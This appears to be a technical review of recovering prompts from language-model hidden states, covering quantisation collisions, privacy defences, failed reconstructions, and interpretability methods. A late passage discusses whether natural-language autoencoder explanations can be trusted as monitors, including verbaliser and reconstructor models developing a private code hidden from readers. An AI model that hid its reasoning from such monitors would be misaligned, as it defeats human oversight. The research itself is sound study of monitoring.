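Von Strauss derived a condition that rules out such collisions. If the smallest distance between any two states is m, and each state has d entries, then rounding to multiples of δ keeps all the states different as long as

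δ < m/√d

Rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, and therefore the whole state by at most √d · δ/2. The condition keeps this below m/2, so two states cannot round to the same vector.

Von Strauss rounded the last states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 and 4 bits per entry. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deepest layers. The step size depended on the largest entry in each layer, so a few extreme values made the rounding coarse for all the others. If the largest entry is 30, for example, 4-bit rounding has steps of 4, and every entry between −2 and 2 becomes zero. Separate scales for different entries would probably preserve more.

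According to von Strauss, the condition correctly predicts where collisions appear. But it is sufficient for safe rounding, not necessary, so states can remain different when it fails. The estimate of m was also too high, because it was the first percentile of nearest-neighbour distances, and about 1% of the prompts had a neighbour closer than that.

Storing the model's weights in fewer bits does not necessarily make its hidden states less precise, because the model can still calculate them in a finer format. Nikolaou and colleagues measured the smallest distance between hidden states at the last layer for three weight formats.

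| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.281 | 6.597 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.748 | 2.692 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.368 | 20.956 | 8.780 |

They report that coarser weights more than double the smallest distance. This holds for all three models with 8-bit weights, but with 4-bit weights it holds only for Phi-4-mini. They didn't adjust for the length of the state vectors, so the increase may partly reflect longer vectors.

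Dong and colleagues tested four defences against their attacks: quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits; dropout, which sets random entries to zero; random noise in the input embeddings; and Laplace noise, a standard way to provide differential privacy. None fully prevented inversion. Their trained inversion network, which doesn't need the model's weights, kept working unless the defence seriously damaged the model's output. Under Laplace noise, the recovered texts stayed close in meaning to the originals even when the model's answers had become considerably worse.

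The later layers receive the same noisy states as the attacker. If those layers can still produce a good answer, the states must contain much of what the prompt was about, and a network can learn to express that in text. Noise may be more useful for hiding exact details that the answer doesn't depend on, such as the digits of a password.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should have the same data-protection duties for stored hidden states as for prompts. They contrast this with a 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, which argued that a model's weights are not personal data. The Hamburg paper concerned training data, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' case is strongest for full grids of hidden states, from which attackers can already recover the text.

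### How many prompts fit into one state

A model cannot give every prompt its own hidden state if there are more prompts than possible states, however it is trained. Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, so the longest prompt it accepts, 1,024 tokens, takes about 15,992 bits. A last state of 768 numbers in 32-bit form holds 24,576 bits, so there are enough possible states for every prompt to have its own.

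In 16-bit form the state holds 12,288 bits, enough for 786 tokens. There are more sequences of 787 tokens than possible states, so at least two sequences must share a state. The table gives the length at which sequences first outnumber states for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B, whose states have 4,096 numbers.

| Model | Bits per number | Bits per state | Collisions certain from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32 | 24,576 | 1,574 tokens (over the limit) |
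| GPT-2 | 16 | 12,288 | 787 tokens |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 6,144 | 394 tokens |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 3,072 | 197 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 131,072 | 7,725 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 65,536 | 3,863 tokens |

Llama-3.1 accepts prompts of about 131,000 tokens, so it must have collisions even in 32-bit form. Collisions can also occur with shorter prompts, since a model need not use all the available states.

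This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that each entry of a state is a real number with unlimited digits. Even one such number can hold a text of any length. For example, the token IDs 464, 318 and 13, written with five digits each, become 0.004640031800013. Rounding that number to ten decimal places removes the third token. Rounding to 16 bits can likewise give two GPT-2 prompts the same state, even though their exact states differ.

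Long prompts also force some states to be very close together before any rounding. Suppose N prompts have states no longer than R, and the closest two states are m apart. Balls of radius m/2 around the states don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + m/2. Comparing the volumes gives

m ≤ 2R / (N^(1/d) − 1)

For GPT-2 prompts of 1,024 tokens, N^(1/d) is about 1.85 million, so the closest two states are at most about a millionth of R apart. For Llama-3.1-8B prompts at the full context length, the gap m is less than 10⁻¹⁶³ of R. The theorem still applies to a gap that small, but no computer could measure it between stored states.

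The experiments found no collisions because they could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Most possible prompts are also meaningless strings of tokens. If ordinary English takes about 5 bits per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of 32, a typical text of 1,024 tokens needs about 5,100 bits. That fits into GPT-2's hidden state at 16-bit precision, so there aren't enough ordinary texts of that length to force a collision.

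The limit doesn't apply to a full grid of hidden states, because each token adds its own row. In GPT-2, each row has 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision, and identifying a token takes fewer than 16 bits.

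## What failed reconstructions from GPT-2 and Llama show

Some early inversion attempts failed so badly that hidden states seemed to lose most of the prompt. In a series of online write-ups that began in 2023, including *Sentence Representation with Language Models* and *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Badger tried to rebuild short sentences from GPT-2 and Llama. He concluded that trained GPT-2 models can't tell English from gibberish. The work is exploratory and covers only a handful of sentences, usually with one printed result per setting and no recovery rates.

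### One layer of GPT-2 before and after training

Badger mostly searched over embedding vectors, whose entries started as random numbers close to 0.5. Plain gradient descent reduced the ℓ1 distance between the model's output and the target, and the pseudo-inverse readout turned the final vectors into tokens. This method recovered "This is a prompt sentence." in 60 steps on a small non-transformer network, so it can work.

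Badger next tried to recover text from the first layer of an untrained GPT-2, whose weights are random, and attached the output matrix, which computes a logit for each vocabulary item. After a few hundred steps, the search for "The sky is blue." returned "Lime Lime is blueactly". Longer runs returned "Terr sky is blue." and, from about 1,000 steps, sometimes the exact sentence, though most results still contained an error. With all twelve untrained layers, 2,000 steps produced texts such as "coastline DVDs isIGHTweak".

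The trained GPT-2 was much harder to invert. With the output matrix attached, the search needed about 100 times as many steps to get equally close to the target, and often it never did. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers made little difference, so rounding errors in the gradients were probably not the cause. Removing the output matrix made the search more than 100 times faster on one layer, but the text was still unreadable, and much of it was strings such as "PsyNetMessage" and "srfAttach". Badger took this as evidence that trained language models can't distinguish gibberish from language.

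One run is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Badger started the search from a mix of 99.9% true vectors and 0.1% random noise, which the readout would almost certainly have turned into the right sentence. After a thousand steps, the readout matched "This is a prompt sentence." only at "a" and the full stop. The true vectors have a loss of zero, so the search had moved away from the best possible solution. Either the loss rose because the steps were too large, or it fell as the search followed a path on which the output barely changes. Badger doesn't report the starting loss, which would show which happened.

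### What the distance test measured

Badger considered a search close enough to the target when

‖O(v) − O(e)‖₁ < ‖O(e + noise) − O(e)‖₁

Here e stands for the embedding vectors of the true prompt, v for the optimised vectors, and O for the model's output at the chosen layer. The optimised vectors pass if their output is closer to the target than the output of the true prompt with slight noise added to its embeddings. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each entry.

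The test uses v before rounding, so it measures the soft loss. To show that a string of nonsense tokens is an equivalent input to "The sky is blue.", Badger would have had to run the embeddings of those tokens through the model and measure the distance again. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* reports no such measurement.

For a few nonsense texts, mostly from untrained models, Badger reports that the model predicted the same next token as for the original. This is a much weaker condition than matching the hidden state, because there are only 50,257 possible predictions. Vast numbers of prompts therefore share each one, even if their hidden states are far apart.

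The distance test is also very loose for an untrained GPT-2. The noise vector has 768 entries and a length of about 1.4. The standard GPT-2 code draws untrained embedding entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, so two different tokens are about 0.8 apart. The noise therefore moves the input further than replacing every token would. At least one search on a single GPT-2 layer passed the test with the text "Engine casino ozlf Territ".

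Nikolaou and colleagues' results contradict Badger's conclusion. They used SipIt to recover every test prompt exactly from the same trained model, the smallest GPT-2. If nonsense tokens produced nearly the same hidden states as the real ones, SipIt would sometimes have accepted them instead.

In a later paper, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) distinguishes text inputs from arbitrary continuous ones. Badger writes that all language models are invertible in an "input-restricted sense", because in practice they give each text in a finite collection its own output. But an arbitrary continuous input with a matching output need not resemble the original. The GPT-2 searches tested only continuous inputs.

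### Where the strange tokens came from

The strange tokens probably came from the readout. The small network contained no transformer layer, yet a third of the way through the search on it, the readout included "guiActiveUn" and "Cosponsors". The Japanese word for Zeus appeared in results from both a small network and a trained GPT-2 layer, and both tests used GPT-2's trained embedding matrix. When a vector isn't close to any token, the pseudo-inverse seems to favour a few unusual ones.

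In an untrained embedding matrix, all the vectors are drawn from the same random distribution, so no token stands out. A failed search then returns more ordinary words, such as "stock" and "benevolent". Badger attributed this difference to the transformer layer and suggested that training had separated real sentences from similar ones. The many repeated tokens may appear because every position starts near the same point, so an unfinished search can easily return the same token at several positions.

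Restricting the readout gave a better result. In *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, Badger limited it to the five tokens of "The sky is blue." and recovered the sentence exactly from one trained GPT-2 layer after 2,000 steps. Picking each token at random from those five would succeed once in 3,125 tries on average, so the optimised vectors probably contained information about the right tokens. With some tuning, the restricted method worked for up to four layers, but rarely for all twelve.

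The restricted readout requires the tokens of the original text, so it can be used to diagnose a failure but not to recover an unknown text. It also stopped working when Badger allowed the thirteen tokens of "The sky is blue or red depending on the time of day." After 20,000 steps, the result was "day or day blue or", with one token in the right place. Recovering the sentence from the same model before training took only 200 steps, so the readout wasn't the only problem with the trained layer.

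Badger also searched over vocabulary-sized lists with no softmax. This failed on trained and untrained GPT-2 layers, probably in part because the random starting values dominated the readout. Replacing the trained embedding matrix with an untrained one didn't help. Matching the outputs of three layers at once didn't help either, although the published code for that test runs the first layer three times instead of running the first three layers.

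Searching for one token at a time also failed, even on an untrained model. Badger concluded that the sequential nature of language did not cause the poor reconstructions. But the result, which began "Pegasus quarantine", had the wrong first token, and the first hidden state depends on no other token. The published code also appears to omit the preceding tokens when it searches for later ones, whereas SipIt includes them.

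### Recognisable text from larger models

Badger had more success with larger models. The table shows the text that the embedding search returned on trained models for "The sky is blue." after 200 to 2,000 steps.

| Model | Layers inverted | Text returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 1 | The skyeton resp cease |
| Llama 7B | 1 | The sky is blue2 |
| Llama 7B | 12 | havior skyichtetfiterson |
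| Llama 13B | 2 | The sky is blue. |
| Llama 30B | 12 | The sky Stage blueInd |
| Llama 30B | 21 | Finally sky established blue instead |

Badger inferred that larger models pass on more information about their input. But Llama also differs from GPT-2 in vocabulary and design, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 produced nonsense just as the smallest one did. The unreadable result from layer 12 of Llama 7B also doesn't show that the layer lacks the text. Dong and colleagues later recovered almost a third of their short prompts exactly from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, a closely related model.

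The Llama tests may also have used hidden states that differ from those in normal use. In *Information between tokens* (2024), Badger notes that the attention code in one Llama experiment lacked the causal mask, and the code for the other Llama tests calls the layers in a similar way. A search can still work because the target and the guess go through the same computation.

The choice of distance made a large difference when Badger searched over vocabulary-sized lists on Llama. With ℓ1 distance, the search recovered no recognisable text from Llama 7B or Llama 30B, even from the first layer. With cosine similarity, it recovered "This is hasta prompt sentence" from the first layer of Llama 7B, with one word wrong. It also got only one word wrong in a longer sentence about the film character Boba Fett.

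Short prompts still failed, and almost every one-word prompt, including "George", came back as "que". An embedding search with cosine similarity recovered "George". Changing the distance measure or the search variables does not change the target hidden states, so those states contained the text in these cases and the failures came from the search.

Badger tried recovering text from only some of the 4,096 numbers at each position in Llama 7B. The search recovered every token of "Mario the man versus Mario the idea" with 2,202 of them, but none with 2,201. When Badger used only the attention parts of the layers, the minimum was 2,083, and a different set of 2,083 numbers also worked.

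Badger compares this to a noisy communication channel, where messages suddenly become unreadable when the sender transmits more information than the channel can carry. But 2,201 numbers of 16 bits each hold about 35,000 bits, and identifying one of Llama's 32,000 tokens takes only 15 bits. The search also has no natural limit at 2,202, because it has fewer equations than unknowns in both cases. A step size close to the point of instability could cause a sudden drop like this. Repeating the search with other prompts, starting points and step sizes would show whether the limit is real.

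### Transformers compared with masked mixers

*Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (Badger, 2024) uses the same embedding search to compare masked mixers with attention-based language models. In a masked mixer, each position combines the earlier ones using weights that are the same for every text, whereas attention computes new weights for each text. Badger trained small eight-layer models of both kinds on children's stories, tried to recover texts from their last-layer hidden states, and measured the share of positions with a wrong token.

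The search recovered very little text from the transformers, though somewhat more after they were trained. It recovered text from untrained mixers almost perfectly, and larger mixers remained easy to invert after training. The gap between transformers and mixers shrank considerably when both were trained on about ten times as many examples. When the search used only the last position's state, it again recovered more from the mixers, but it failed on both kinds of model for texts of 512 tokens.

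In Badger's comparison, a short gradient search inverts mixers more easily than transformers. One likely reason is that the weights between positions stay fixed in a mixer, while in a transformer they change whenever the search changes the input. The experiment doesn't establish Badger's conclusion that attention discards information, because the search ran for only 500 steps, a number Badger calls somewhat arbitrary, and used the same distance test on unrounded vectors. Badger acknowledges that another method might give different results, and SipIt recovers complete prompts from the last layer of a transformer.

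For single vectors, Badger later replaced the gradient search with trained decoders. From the last position's state, decoders recovered about 35% of the tokens in 16-token texts for Llama and Qwen models, but only 5% to 6% in 512-token texts. As a control, Badger took a mixer trained to compress 512 tokens into one vector and trained a new decoder on its output. This decoder recovered 77% of the tokens, so the method alone doesn't explain the low scores. A better decoder might still recover more, so the scores are only a lower bound on the information in the vector.

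### Telling the causes apart

A reconstruction can fail because the hidden state doesn't contain the information, the problem is poorly conditioned, the search is stuck in a local minimum, or the readout picks the wrong token. A problem is poorly conditioned if the output changes a lot when the input moves in some directions and hardly at all when it moves in others. The checks below assume the experimenter knows the original prompt.

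| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Run other texts through the model as real tokens | A different text reproduces the target |
| Poor conditioning | Move the input slightly in many directions and compare the changes in output | Some directions change the output far less than others |
| Local minimum | Restart from other points, and measure the loss on the straight line from the result to the true vectors | Restarts end at different losses, and the loss rises before it falls |
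| Poor readout | Compare the optimised vector with the true token's embedding, and try other readouts | The two vectors are close, but the readout picks another token |

The first check should include the text the search returned. If its discrete loss is high, the text isn't equivalent to the prompt. That alone doesn't prove the information is present, because some other text might still match. For a full grid of hidden states, the experimenter can settle this by testing every vocabulary token at each position, as SipIt does when necessary.

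Several causes can contribute to the same failed search. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the GPT-2 errors that occurred despite a low soft loss to flat regions, where the vector can stop far from the right token without raising the loss. Missing information can't explain these errors, because the wrong tokens had a much higher discrete loss than the right ones. Measuring the distance between the optimised vector and the right token's embedding would help distinguish a flat region from a poor readout.

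The first check matters most for the results in *Information between tokens*. Badger hid the first row of the first layer's output and tried to recover the whole prompt from the other rows. For Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and for Mistral 7B, the search often recovered most of the other tokens but could not recover the first. Badger concluded that attention passes on too little information to identify a token from the later rows.

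The later rows depend on the first token only through attention, so its effect may be small but still measurable. One could check this by keeping the other tokens fixed, trying all 32,000 tokens in the first position, and comparing the visible rows with the target. If only the right token matched, the rows would contain enough information to identify it, and the gradient search would have failed to find it. Badger doesn't report this test.

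### What the experiments show about conditioning

Badger's clearest evidence about conditioning comes from applying the output matrix directly to a layer's output. This step normally loses no information, because the full set of logits determines the layer's output. It still made the search on a trained layer more than 100 times slower.

Badger also searched for input changes that barely affect the output of a trained twelve-layer GPT-2. The search started from the true vectors of "The sky is blue.", repeatedly changed some of their entries at random, and used gradient descent on the rest to restore the output. The input moved about ten times as far as the output, and nearly 100 times as far with more gradient steps between random changes. As the input moved, the readout changed to "elsius sky is blue." and then lost more words. Continuous inputs can therefore move far from a sentence with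 little effect on the output.

Other directions have a much stronger effect. In another test, Badger moved the input at right angles to a gradient, expecting little change, but the output moved more than 20 times as far as the input. The method held only the sum of the output's entries roughly constant, so individual entries could still change a lot.

A model with two inputs, x and y, shows why such differences slow a search down. Suppose its output is (20x, 0.1y), the target is (0, 0), and the search starts at x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is

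400x² + 0.01y²

With a learning rate of 0.00125, the first step sets x to zero and reduces the loss from 400.01 to 0.01. But y has fallen only to 0.999975, and it takes about 28,000 steps to halve. The loss is therefore almost zero after one step, although y is still wrong. A learning rate above 0.0025 would make x grow at every step. Adam helps here by rescaling each variable separately, but it helps less when the flat direction combines many variables.

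In Badger's results, the trained GPT-2 layer was much harder to invert than the untrained one, but Llama 7B showed the opposite. After 1,500 search steps for "The sky is blue", the first layer of an untrained Llama 7B yielded "leaf leaf Connect leaf", while the trained model yielded every word correctly, followed by a stray "2". Measuring how strongly each layer's output responds to different input directions, before and after training, would separate the effect of training from that of the search settings.

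## What a representation makes easy to recover, and what the model uses

A successful inversion returns the prompt, which an interpretability researcher usually already has. SipIt recovers the same text from the first layer of GPT-2 as from the last, so the text can't show what the layers in between computed.

Recovering the full prompt from a hidden state also doesn't show which properties of the prompt the model uses. Anyone who can rebuild the prompt can work out whether it is polite, or whether its number of letters is prime. The state therefore contains both answers, but this is not evidence that GPT-2 counts letters and checks for primes. If every prompt has its own hidden state, then the state determines every property of the prompt, whether or not the model uses that property.

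### Presence, extraction and use

A hidden state can contain a property that is hard to extract, or one that is easy to extract but doesn't affect the output. Suppose a state consists of three independent numbers, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The next layer outputs "yes" if a and b are equal and "no" otherwise.

| Property | Present | Readable by a linear classifier | Affects the output |
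|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a and b have the same sign | yes | no | yes |
| The sign of c | yes | yes | no |

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It can recover c directly, but not whether a and b match, because neither number alone carries any information about that. A researcher who relied on linear classifiers would miss the property the model uses and find c, which the model ignores.

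Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of how much a given kind of predictor can extract. Let V be a set of prediction methods, X the state and Y the property. H(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves without seeing X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the method gave to the correct answer. H(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise when the method does see X. The usable information is the difference:

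I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In the example, the best guess without the state is 50:50 for either property, which gives a surprise of 1 bit. Given the state, a linear classifier can predict c with arbitrarily high certainty, so the usable information about c is 1 bit. Its best prediction of whether the signs match is still 50:50, so the usable information about that property is zero. If V contains every possible method, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information, which is 1 bit for both properties.

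Now suppose a layer adds a fourth number to the state, the product of a and b. Mutual information stays the same, because a and b already determined the product. But the information a linear classifier can use to tell whether their signs match rises from zero to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information but makes the message readable. SipIt has to run the model many times to recover the prompt, so its success shows that the prompt is present in the state but not how easily any part of the model could read it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same distinction to neural representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information that a given predictor can't use.

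### Inputs that produce nearly the same activation

Another way to study a representation is to collect many inputs that produce almost the same vector and look for what they have in common. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, did this for activations, a term that covers hidden states and other internal vectors, such as the output of a single attention head. For an observed activation z, they define the set

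{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here f(x) is the activation that input x produces, and D is a distance. In two of the case studies, D is the straight-line distance divided by the length of z, and ε is 0.1, so an activation may differ from z by up to a tenth of z's length. If the set contains "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" but no sentences about anyone else, the activation identifies the subject but little else about the sentence.

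Listing every possible input is usually impossible, so Huang and colleagues train a small decoder to generate inputs from activations. They add noise to the activation and sample at a high temperature to vary the results. They run each input through the original model and measure how far the resulting activation is from z. This check keeps wrong inputs out of the set, but the decoder could still miss groups of inputs that belong in it. In one case study, they list every input to check for such gaps.

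Their simplest case is a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. It gets 99.53% of test cases right. For a prompt in which "g" occurs three times, Huang and colleagues looked at three activations:

- After attention in the first layer, the activation at the letter following the bar identifies "g" but gives only a rough count. Some inputs with four occurrences are closer to it than some with three.
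- After the first layer's feed-forward network, only inputs with three occurrences remain within the threshold.
- In the second layer, the activation at the colon still gives the count, but inputs that ask about "c" or "m" are now also within the threshold.

The letter is therefore almost irrelevant by the time the model predicts the count. Huang and colleagues say that its identity is largely but not completely removed. A method that exploits even tiny remaining differences might still recover "g" at the colon, and its output would not show that the letter's identity had been mostly removed.

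They tested this account with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and measures the effect on the output. The replacement came from a prompt that differed in one letter before the bar. Replacing the first-layer attention output at the letter after the bar produced the whole change in the prediction, and then replacing the second-layer output at the colon as well added almost nothing. When they replaced the output at the colon first, that produced the whole change. So the count passes from the letter after the bar to the colon and has no other important route to the output.

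Huang and colleagues also used the method to explain the errors of a model trained to add three-digit numbers, which got 98.01% of sums right. The sets of similar inputs showed that the activations used to predict the first digit of the answer did not consistently include the carry from the ones place. The researchers traced all of the model's mistakes to this fault.

They chose the threshold ε by varying it until they could read coherent concepts from the results, which leaves room for error. A smaller threshold shrinks the set towards the original input, while a larger one lets in inputs that differ in properties the activation distinguishes. Patching provides evidence that doesn't depend on ε.

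### Measuring consistency in larger models

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended this approach to models with up to 7 billion parameters. They give each input a probability that falls with its distance from the target activation ẑ:

P(x; ẑ) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ)/ε)

The function k can fall gradually, like a bell curve, or drop to zero at a threshold, as in InversionView. A generator based on GPT-2 learns to produce such inputs from slightly noisy activations. Without the noise, the generator memorised the one input paired with each activation. On a shared test with a fixed threshold, 3.5% of the generator's samples fell outside the threshold, compared with 10.2% of InversionView's.

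Luo and colleagues also replaced visual inspection with a score called the feature consistency rate. It is the share of sampled inputs that agree with the original input on a chosen feature, such as the name of a person in the sentence. A high rate means nearby activations nearly always share the feature.

They used this score to study how Gemma-2-2B translates single words after seeing three examples in the prompt. Earlier research had found that hidden states in a few middle layers represent the task. Researchers took the final hidden state from a prompt that lists several English–French pairs and ends with the English word "lead", and inserted it while the model processed the word "black" with no examples. If the model outputs "noir", the inserted state contained the instruction to translate into French. If it outputs "plomb", the French for "lead", the state contained the answer to the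 first prompt.

The consistency rates suggest why only some layers produce "noir". The translation task becomes detectable in the attention outputs at around layer 13, but the word to be translated appears only from about layer 16. Between those layers, the model has added the task to the hidden state but not yet the word. The order is the same in Llama-2-7B. Luo and colleagues think the task information is still there in later layers, masked by the answer. The patching test can't confirm this, because an output of "plomb" shows only that the answer is present.

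The rates for different features aren't directly comparable. The experiment used six translation tasks in equal numbers, so a generator that ignored the activation would match the task about one time in six but almost never match the word. The relevant measure is how far each rate exceeds its own chance level.

In another test, Luo and colleagues used prompts such as "People in [City] usually speak" and asked which attribute the final hidden state represented, in this case language. InverseScope did better than sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of learned features. But the test credited it for generating the right sentence template, which is part of the prompt, so the result shows that the wording is easy to extract from the state, but not that the model has retrieved the city's language.

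### Text from a single vector

InverseScope works reliably only on inputs of a few dozen tokens from a narrow task. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover ordinary Wikipedia text from the last position's hidden state alone. They trained an adapter, a small two-layer network, to turn that state into a sequence of embedding vectors, one per token of the original text. An existing language model then generates the text from these vectors. In most experiments, they trained only the adapter, using 640,000 passages.

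The table gives scores out of 100 for 16-token passages, using Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder and the best layer of each target model. ROUGE-1 measures overlap in single tokens, and ROUGE-2 measures overlap in adjacent pairs of tokens. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the recovered text preserved entities (names and other details) and the topic.

| Target model | Layer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entities | Topic |
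|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 | 64 | 42 | 64 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 55 | 35 | 75 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 48 | 28 | 74 | 91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 46 | 25 | 72 | 89 |

A larger decoder didn't reliably help. On Mistral's states, Qwen-2.5-72B reached a ROUGE-1 of 51, about the same as Llama-3.2-3B, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

Exact wording is lost much faster than the topic as passages get longer. In the next table, each model decodes its own hidden states.

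| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 42 | 77 | 93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 28 | 74 | 91 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 13 | 60 | 82 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 30 | 8 | 41 | 72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 30 | 7 | 39 | 68 |

ROUGE-1 stays at 30 between 128 and 256 tokens, probably because long texts share many common words regardless of topic. The entity ratings are also generous. For example, one passage introduced a list of people called Rob James, including a singer, and its reconstruction introduced a list of people called Mark Jones, also including a singer.

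The adapter recovers less of the prompt's wording from deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-1 falls from 48 at layer 10 to 40 at layer 30, while the topic score falls only from 91 to 88. In exact arithmetic, the last state at layer 30 should still identify the prompt, so the wording is probably still present but harder for this adapter to read.

Zhao and colleagues tested unfamiliar text using short summaries of patient notes. With Mistral-7B as the target and Qwen-2.5-14B as the decoder, token F1 fell from 42 on Wikipedia to 26 on the summaries, and the topic score fell from 86 to 64. The trained inverter of Morris and colleagues, adapted to the same states, had a token F1 of 13 and a topic score of 21 on the summaries.

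The summaries may have been more familiar to the decoder than to the adapter, because Qwen-2.5-32B wrote them, following an instruction that fixed their contents, and the decoder belongs to the same model family. Zhao and colleagues argue that the choice of decoder doesn't explain their advantage, because a small Llama decoder did as well as Qwen-2.5-14B, but that comparison used Wikipedia text. Repeating the clinical test with the Llama decoder, on notes written by people, would show whether this familiarity explains the advantage.

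### Words supplied by the decoder

A trained decoder combines two sources of information, which Bayes' rule separates:

P(text | vector) ∝ P(text) · P(vector | text)

The last factor measures how well a text fits the vector. P(text) is the decoder's prior, the probability it assigns to a text before it receives any vector, based on what people tend to write. When the decoder can't distinguish two texts by their fit, the prior determines which one it outputs.

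Suppose a decoder can recover the decade of a birth year, the 1960s, but not the exact year. If 1964 is more common than 1967 in its training data, it outputs 1964, and the text doesn't show that the year is a guess. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the adapted inverter received a state from a biography of the actor Phil LaMarr, born on 24 January 1967. Its output described an actor called David A. Smith, born on 16 December 1964. The inverter recovered the profession and the form of the sentence, but the name and date were plausible inventions.

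Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the prior by training an adapter on mismatched pairs of states and texts. Token F1 fell from 48 to 9, so the decoder wasn't simply writing typical Wikipedia sentences. But this control underestimates the prior, because a decoder that learns only the topic from the state can guess many more words than one that learns nothing. A stricter control would give the decoder the topic in words, without the state, and measure how much of the text it gets right.

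Running the finished text through the target model can expose an invented detail, but it doesn't provide the right text. The adapted inverter used such checks to revise its guesses, but 50 rounds of revision barely improved them.

A gradient search without a fluency penalty doesn't favor likely text. Each token is there because it reduced the distance to the target, or because the search or the readout failed. The failures are usually easy to see, such as a Swedish word inside a date. PIA tests every suggestion from its language model, so the model's prior mainly affects which tokens the search tries.

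A gradient search can fail to recover the text even when the hidden state contains it. The search is also designed to match every number in the state, including those that have no effect on the output, so even a perfect result doesn't show which information in the state the model uses.

### Descriptions instead of reconstructions

Some newer methods ask a language model to describe an activation in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, Patchscopes and LIT, on factual questions such as which currency a country uses. Given the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and the same model also scored 64% when it saw only the prompt.

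Li and colleagues then trained an inverter to rebuild the prompt from the activations and gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary model. That model answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for LIT. A correct answer can therefore come from recovering the prompt from the activations and adding the describing model's own knowledge.

One experiment separated the two models' knowledge by training only the target model on invented people with invented attributes. Neither method could extract any of the attributes from the target model's activations. A second experiment trained only the describing model on the invented facts. LIT then named the right favourite food in 45% of cases, although the target model had never learned it.

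*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in English and checks the descriptions by reconstructing the activations from them. One model, the verbaliser, writes the description. Another, the reconstructor, turns it back into an activation, and training rewards a close match to the original. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models are first trained on summaries of the preceding text, so the descriptions may be closer to summaries of the prompt than to accounts of the computation.

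A close match shows that the description contains enough to regenerate the activation, but individual claims in it can still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released pair of models by running descriptions through the reconstructor and comparing the results with the true activation. The activation's own description gave a closer match than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a closer match than a copy with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the test may have a small ability to detect changed claims or none. The test also assumes that the original description was true, and any errors in it would lower the score.

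The two models could also develop a private code, in which false wording helps the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports such codes in artificial tasks where the researchers knew the truth. Denamganaï found little sign of such a code in the released pair, because rewording a description without changing its meaning made hardly any difference.

These tests cover claims that can be checked against the conversation. Claims about what the model is planning are harder to judge. The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even an implausible description false, because it might still accurately describe the underlying computation.

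### Testing whether the model uses a feature

To support a claim that the model uses a feature, an experimenter has to change that feature inside the model and observe the output. Replacing a whole hidden state changes every property at once, because the state contains the entire prompt. If the output differs, the experimenter can't tell which property was responsible.

The two prompts should therefore differ only in the feature of interest. A second pair that differs in something unrelated serves as a control, since replacing its activations should not change the prediction. The experimenter should also predict the new output in advance, as with "noir" and "plomb", because a model that has merely been disrupted will rarely produce that word.

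One of Luo and colleagues' results illustrates why such a test is needed. They gave GPT-2 sentences in which one person hands an object to another, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. The sampled inputs for one attention head in the tenth layer had different names, but nearly all mentioned a drink, as the original did. The object seems irrelevant to the name. Replacing this head's output with its output for the same sentence, but with a ring instead of the drink, would show whether the object affects the model's choice of name. Even if the name's logit didn't change, the object could still affect other predictions, such as the words that follow.

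A lack of effect can also be misleading when several components carry the same information. GPT-2, for example, has backup heads for this task. Huang and colleagues replace activations cumulatively, in both orders, which helps detect such redundancy because a component's effect appears once its substitutes have also been replaced.

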